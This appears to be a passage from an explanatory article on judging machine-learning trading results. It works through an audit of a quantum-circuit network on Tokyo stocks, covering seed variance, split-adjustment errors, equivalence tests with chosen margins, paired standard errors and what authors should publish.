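These tests compare each model with zero, but the original claim was about the gap between two models, which is 1.34 over 241 days. By the paired formula, that gap would be significant at the 5% level if the two models' returns had a correlation above about 0.78, without correcting for the number of models tried. The audit doesn't report a test of the gap, so it casts more doubt on the claim that the quantum model made money than on the claim that it beat the Transformer.

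The audit gives four reasons for the earlier advantage:

1. The test had only 22 days.
2. The headline came from one seed. In the new experiments, changing the seed moved the ratio of the main models by up to 2.2 over a block of 125 days.
3. The code adjusted prices for share splits in the wrong direction.
4. The conventional encoder produced much of the gain. Without the circuit, the network already had a ratio of 0.412.

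The split error is easy to make. Suppose a share trades at 2,000 yen, then splits in two and trades at 1,000 the next day. To make the prices comparable, a researcher should halve every price before the split. The code instead halved every price from the last day before the split onwards, which gave 2,000, 1,000 and 500 on successive days and turned one false fall of 50% into two. Among the 610 stocks with such adjustments, this method produced 1,418 daily moves of more than 30%, compared with 718 with unadjusted prices and 16 with the correct adjustment. The false moves then entered the model's measures of momentum and volatility.

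According to the audit, the encoder accounts for most of the gain over the Transformer, but its share calculated from the published ratios is (0.412 − 0.313) / (0.538 − 0.313) = 44%. The other three problems are reasons to distrust the gain, but the audit doesn't measure how much each one added. According to an appendix, the 241-day scoring also corrected the split error, but in the main text the features are described as unchanged. If the main text is right, the ratio of 1.80 also depends on faulty prices.

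### A test built to isolate the circuit

The team then designed a new experiment with eleven models. Six were versions of the network:

- the circuit trained with the rest of the network
- the circuit frozen at its random starting values
- a conventional function in place of the circuit, with the same number of adjustable values
- no circuit
- the trained circuit as the only input to the last layers
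- the frozen circuit as the only input to the last layers

The other five were conventional baselines, including gradient-boosted trees, which often win forecasting competitions. The team trained each model with five seeds in each of four walk-forward blocks, which together covered 500 test days from June 2019 to August 2021. It discarded 20 days between the training data and each test block so that no test input overlapped with training. It also kept a later 135-day period as a locked holdout, to be used only after the designs were final.

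The table shows seven of the eleven. Each ratio comes from the average of the five seeds' daily returns, before costs.

| Model | Sharpe ratio, 500 days | 95% interval | Seed spread | Sharpe ratio, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.11 | −1.09 to 1.27 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| No circuit | −0.01 | −1.21 to 1.13 | 0.20 | 1.83 |
| Trained circuit | −0.09 | −1.27 to 1.04 | 0.14 | 1.49 |
| Frozen circuit | −0.10 | −1.29 to 1.03 | 0.15 | 1.51 |
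| Conventional substitute | −0.22 | −1.49 to 0.97 | 0.35 | 1.57 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.42 | −1.72 to 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| LSTM | −0.50 | −1.69 to 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

All eleven intervals include zero. The Transformer has the highest deflated ratio, 0.17, which implies that luck among the 55 runs would produce a best ratio of about 0.8. The earlier objection to counting averaged seeds as trials doesn't matter here, because the Transformer's ratio is only 0.15 standard errors above zero even as a single trial. The Transformer is the only model with a positive average return before costs, and its break-even cost is just 0.49 basis points.

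The test dates affected the results far more than the model design did. As described earlier, nearly all runs lost money in one block and nearly all made money in the next. In the holdout, all nine models that the team tested had positive Sharpe ratios. The Transformer fell from first place to sixth, and the network without a circuit came first. But a ratio over 135 days has a standard error of 1.4, and the best deflated ratio was only 0.42.

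The team opened the holdout three times: for the network models, for the boosted trees it added later, and for a rerun. It needed the rerun because it hadn't saved the working copies of the code that produced the first results. The saved code gave the same result every time, but it didn't reproduce the earlier runs. One model's holdout Sharpe ratio changed by 1.66 between the two sets of runs even though its design was the same, which is more than the range across all nine models in the table of holdout results.

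### Showing that a difference is small

The trained and frozen circuits have Sharpe ratios of −0.088 and −0.096. The lack of a significant difference between them doesn't show that they are equally good. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least a stated margin, and checks whether the data contradict it.

The method comes from drug research, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, apply it to repeated training runs. For a measured difference d with standard error se, the usual procedure is:

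1. Choose a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Calculate (d + δ) / se, which tests whether the true difference is above −δ.
3. Calculate (δ − d) / se, which tests whether it is below δ.
4. Declare the models equivalent at the 5% level if both results exceed 1.645.

This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 × se, lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on one side.

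For the trained and frozen circuits, d is 0.008 and se is 0.0075. The audit tried margins of 0.03, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. With the smallest margin, 0.03, the two results are 5.1 and 2.9, so the circuits pass. The audit's bootstrap version of the test gives a p-value of 0.0055. The next table shows this and other comparisons from the audit, with 90% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

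| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Smallest margin passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained minus frozen, Tokyo | 0.008 | 0.0075 | −0.004 to 0.020 | 0.03 |
| Trained minus frozen, US stocks | −0.002 | 0.0073 | −0.014 to 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Trained minus frozen, longer training | 0.000 | 0.043 | −0.07 to 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Trained minus frozen, circuit as only input | 0.059 | 0.054 | −0.03 to 0.15 | 0.25 |
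| Trained minus frozen, another circuit design | −0.032 | 0.091 | −0.18 to 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Trained minus no circuit, Tokyo | −0.082 | 0.120 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.50 |

None of these differences is significant in an ordinary test, but they support very different conclusions. In the first two rows, training the circuit clearly made no useful difference. In the last row, the circuit could be raising the Sharpe ratio by 0.1 or lowering it by more than 0.2. The audit concludes only that the circuit contributes less than half a unit. By the normal approximation, a margin of 0.30 would also have just passed.

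The standard errors differ because some pairs of models are much more alike than others. The trained and frozen versions share their seeds and almost all their trades, and a standard error of 0.0075 over two years implies a correlation of about 0.9999 between their returns. For the version without a circuit, the correlation calculated from the audit is 0.987. The paired formula then gives a standard error of 0.113, close to the bootstrap's 0.120.

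That standard error accounts for variation across dates but not across random seeds. The two versions had spreads of 0.14 and 0.20 across five seeds, which would raise the standard error to about 0.16 if each version's seeds were independent of the other's. Both versions used the same five seeds, so the true figure is probably lower.

Pairing also protected the comparison from a serious data error. In the team's first run on US stocks, the price source had joined a company's old shares to the new ones issued after its bankruptcy, which created a one-day return of 25,733%. This false return distorted each model's Sharpe ratio and made all the models look almost perfectly correlated. The comparison between trained and frozen circuits hardly changed, because both held the stock that day.

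A difference can be real but too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on 25 matched pairs of BERT language models. On one task, accuracy differed by 0.40 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52, so the difference is clearly above zero but well within a margin of one point.

### Why the margin should come first

The team acknowledges that it chose the margin of 0.03 after seeing the results, as the smallest round number that the standard error could support. This weakens the evidence, because any two models can pass if the researcher sets the margin just beyond the far end of the 90% interval. Models that really differ by the margin will pass at most about 5% of the time if it is fixed in advance, but that limit doesn't hold if it is chosen to fit the data.

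The margin should depend on what a difference is worth. For a portfolio with a volatility of 10%, a Sharpe ratio difference of 0.03 is worth 0.3% of capital a year. If running a circuit cost such a fund 0.5% of capital a year, a gain below 0.05 would not cover the cost, so 0.05 would be a sensible margin. In medicine, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft replacement for an earlier guideline devoted to the choice of margin.

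When nobody set a margin in advance, researchers can report the difference with its 90% interval and let readers apply their own margins. The audit does this by printing the standard error next to each verdict.

Equivalence usually takes even more data than detecting a difference of the same size. If two models are exactly equal, an 80% chance of passing requires

T = 17.1 × (1 − ρ) / δ²

years of data. For a margin of 0.1, that is 17 years at a correlation of 0.99 and 171 years at 0.9. The number of seeds per method follows the same pattern, with the variance between seeds in place of 1 − ρ. A seed spread of 0.15 and a margin of 0.1 would require about 39 runs of each method.

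Knopov compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each, and failed to establish that they were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that the experiment had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence even if the methods were identical, and that it needed 12 runs of each.

### Checking a results table

Most papers don't publish the returns needed for a paired test. Suppose a paper gives only this table and describes A as the new state of the art:

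| Method | Sharpe ratio | Seeds | Test window | Trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (new) | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 3 | 252 days | None |
| B | 1.05 ± 0.12 | 3 | The same 252 days | None |

A reader can still check the gap in six steps:

1. Confirm that both ratios are annual, cover the same dates and combine the seeds in the same way. Find out what the ± means.
2. Calculate the seed error of the gap from the two spreads and the number of seeds.
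3. Calculate the period error for a low and a high plausible correlation between the two methods' returns.
4. Compare the gap with both errors, and work out how long a test would need to be to detect it.
5. Work out how much extra trading by A would cancel the gap.
6. Work out how many variants of A the authors would need to try to get the same gap by luck.

The next table applies the steps, assuming 10% volatility for both methods and a trading cost of 5 basis points. The ± values are standard deviations between seeds.

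| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.12 − 1.05 | 0.07 |
| Seed error | √[(0.15² + 0.12²) / 3] | 0.11 |
| Period error at a correlation of 0.9 | √(2 × 0.1 / 1) | 0.45 |
| Period error at a correlation of 0.99 | √(2 × 0.01 / 1) | 0.14 |
| Years needed to detect 0.07 at a correlation of 0.99 | 7.84 × 0.02 / 0.07² | 32 |
| Extra trading that cancels the gap | 0.07 × 10% / 0.05% | 14 times capital a year |
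| Expected lead of the best of three equal variants at a correlation of 0.99 | 0.85 × √(0.01 / 1) | 0.085 |

The gap is smaller than the seed error and at most half the period error. If the ± values are instead the standard errors of the averages, the seed error rises to 0.19.

The correlation is the hardest input to guess. In the audit, the quantum network's returns correlated at 0.88 to 0.94 with those of four conventional neural networks, and at 0.987 with those of the same network without its circuit. A reasonable guess is therefore about 0.9 for two different architectures and about 0.99 for two versions of the same one.

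The spread across seeds also helps estimate how correlated two methods could be. If luck alone makes the runs differ, spreads of 0.15 and 0.12 over one year imply a correlation of about 0.98 between two runs of the same method, and about 0.99 between averages of three such runs. Two different methods are unlikely to be more alike than that unless they share seeds or most of their design, so 0.99 is close to the best case. These estimates are rough because three seeds measure a spread poorly.

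In this best case, the seed and period errors combine to √(0.11² + 0.14²) = 0.18. This slightly overstates the total error, because both include some of the luck in each run's trades. But the gap is only 0.4 standard errors, and no reasonable refinement of the error estimate would make it significant.

Trading costs could easily reverse the ranking, and a reader can't rule this out without turnover figures. At a cost of 5 basis points, A and B would tie if A traded 30% of its capital daily and B traded 24.4%, a difference of 5.6% of capital a day, or 14 times capital a year.

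Very little tuning could also produce a gap this size. If the authors tried three equally good variants of A and reported the best, its expected lead over the average variant would be 0.085, which is more than the whole gap. Tuning B just as hard would remove most of this advantage.

A modest gain can pass the same checks with better data. Suppose A's Sharpe ratio is 0.30 higher over ten years, each method is run with ten seeds, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.15, and the two methods' returns have a correlation of 0.95. The seed error is 0.07 and the period error is 0.10, for a total of 0.12, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors. At a trading cost of 5 basis points, A would have to trade an extra 60 times its capital a year to lose its lead.

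Even this result depends on how many variants were tried. The best of 20 equally good variants, with pairwise correlations of 0.95, would beat their average Sharpe ratio by about 0.13 over ten years by chance. If only A was tuned, subtracting this 0.13 leaves a gain of 0.17, or about 1.4 standard errors, which is no longer convincing.

### From "ranked first" to "a better method"

The table with the 0.07 gap supports the claim that A's runs had a higher average Sharpe ratio than B's on these 252 days, before costs. If we take the published averages and spreads at face value, a new run of A has about a 64% chance of beating a new run of B on the same dates.

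The evidence is weaker for other dates. If, before the test, A and B were equally likely to be better, the chance that A has the higher true ratio is about 65% at a correlation of 0.99 and 56% at 0.9, without any allowance for tuning. Someone who has to choose between them, and knows that they cost the same to run and trade, should still choose A, but these probabilities are far from establishing that A is a better method.

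The table doesn't show that A and B are equally good either. In the best case, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.23 to 0.37, so we couldn't call them equivalent even if we treated differences of up to 0.3 as negligible.

A paper that credits A's new layer needs more evidence than a large and reliable lead over B, because A may also have a better encoder or more careful training. The audit tested the circuit's contribution directly by including comparisons with a frozen circuit and with no circuit. Training this circuit added almost nothing for these stocks and features, though that doesn't rule out a benefit from quantum circuits on other tasks.

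### What authors should publish

Five items would let readers carry out nearly all of these checks themselves:

1. **Daily returns before costs, for every model and seed, with dates.** From these a reader can calculate the correlations, the paired intervals and the ratio over any part of the test. For 11 models, 5 seeds and 500 days, this is 27,500 numbers, which fit in a small spreadsheet.
2. **Daily trading volume as a share of capital,** with the convention used to count it.
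3. **The Sharpe ratio of each seed.** The paper should also say how its headline figure combines them and whether it is annual.
4. **The difference from the strongest baseline, with its interval.** If the authors claim that two models are equally good, they should also give the margin and say when they chose it.
5. **The number of configurations tried, and every decision made after seeing test results.** Readers can't recover these from the returns.

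*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* comes close to this standard. The team released its daily returns and the results of each run, and listed eight changes it made after seeing results. But the team lost its first working code, which shows why authors should save the exact version that produced each published number.
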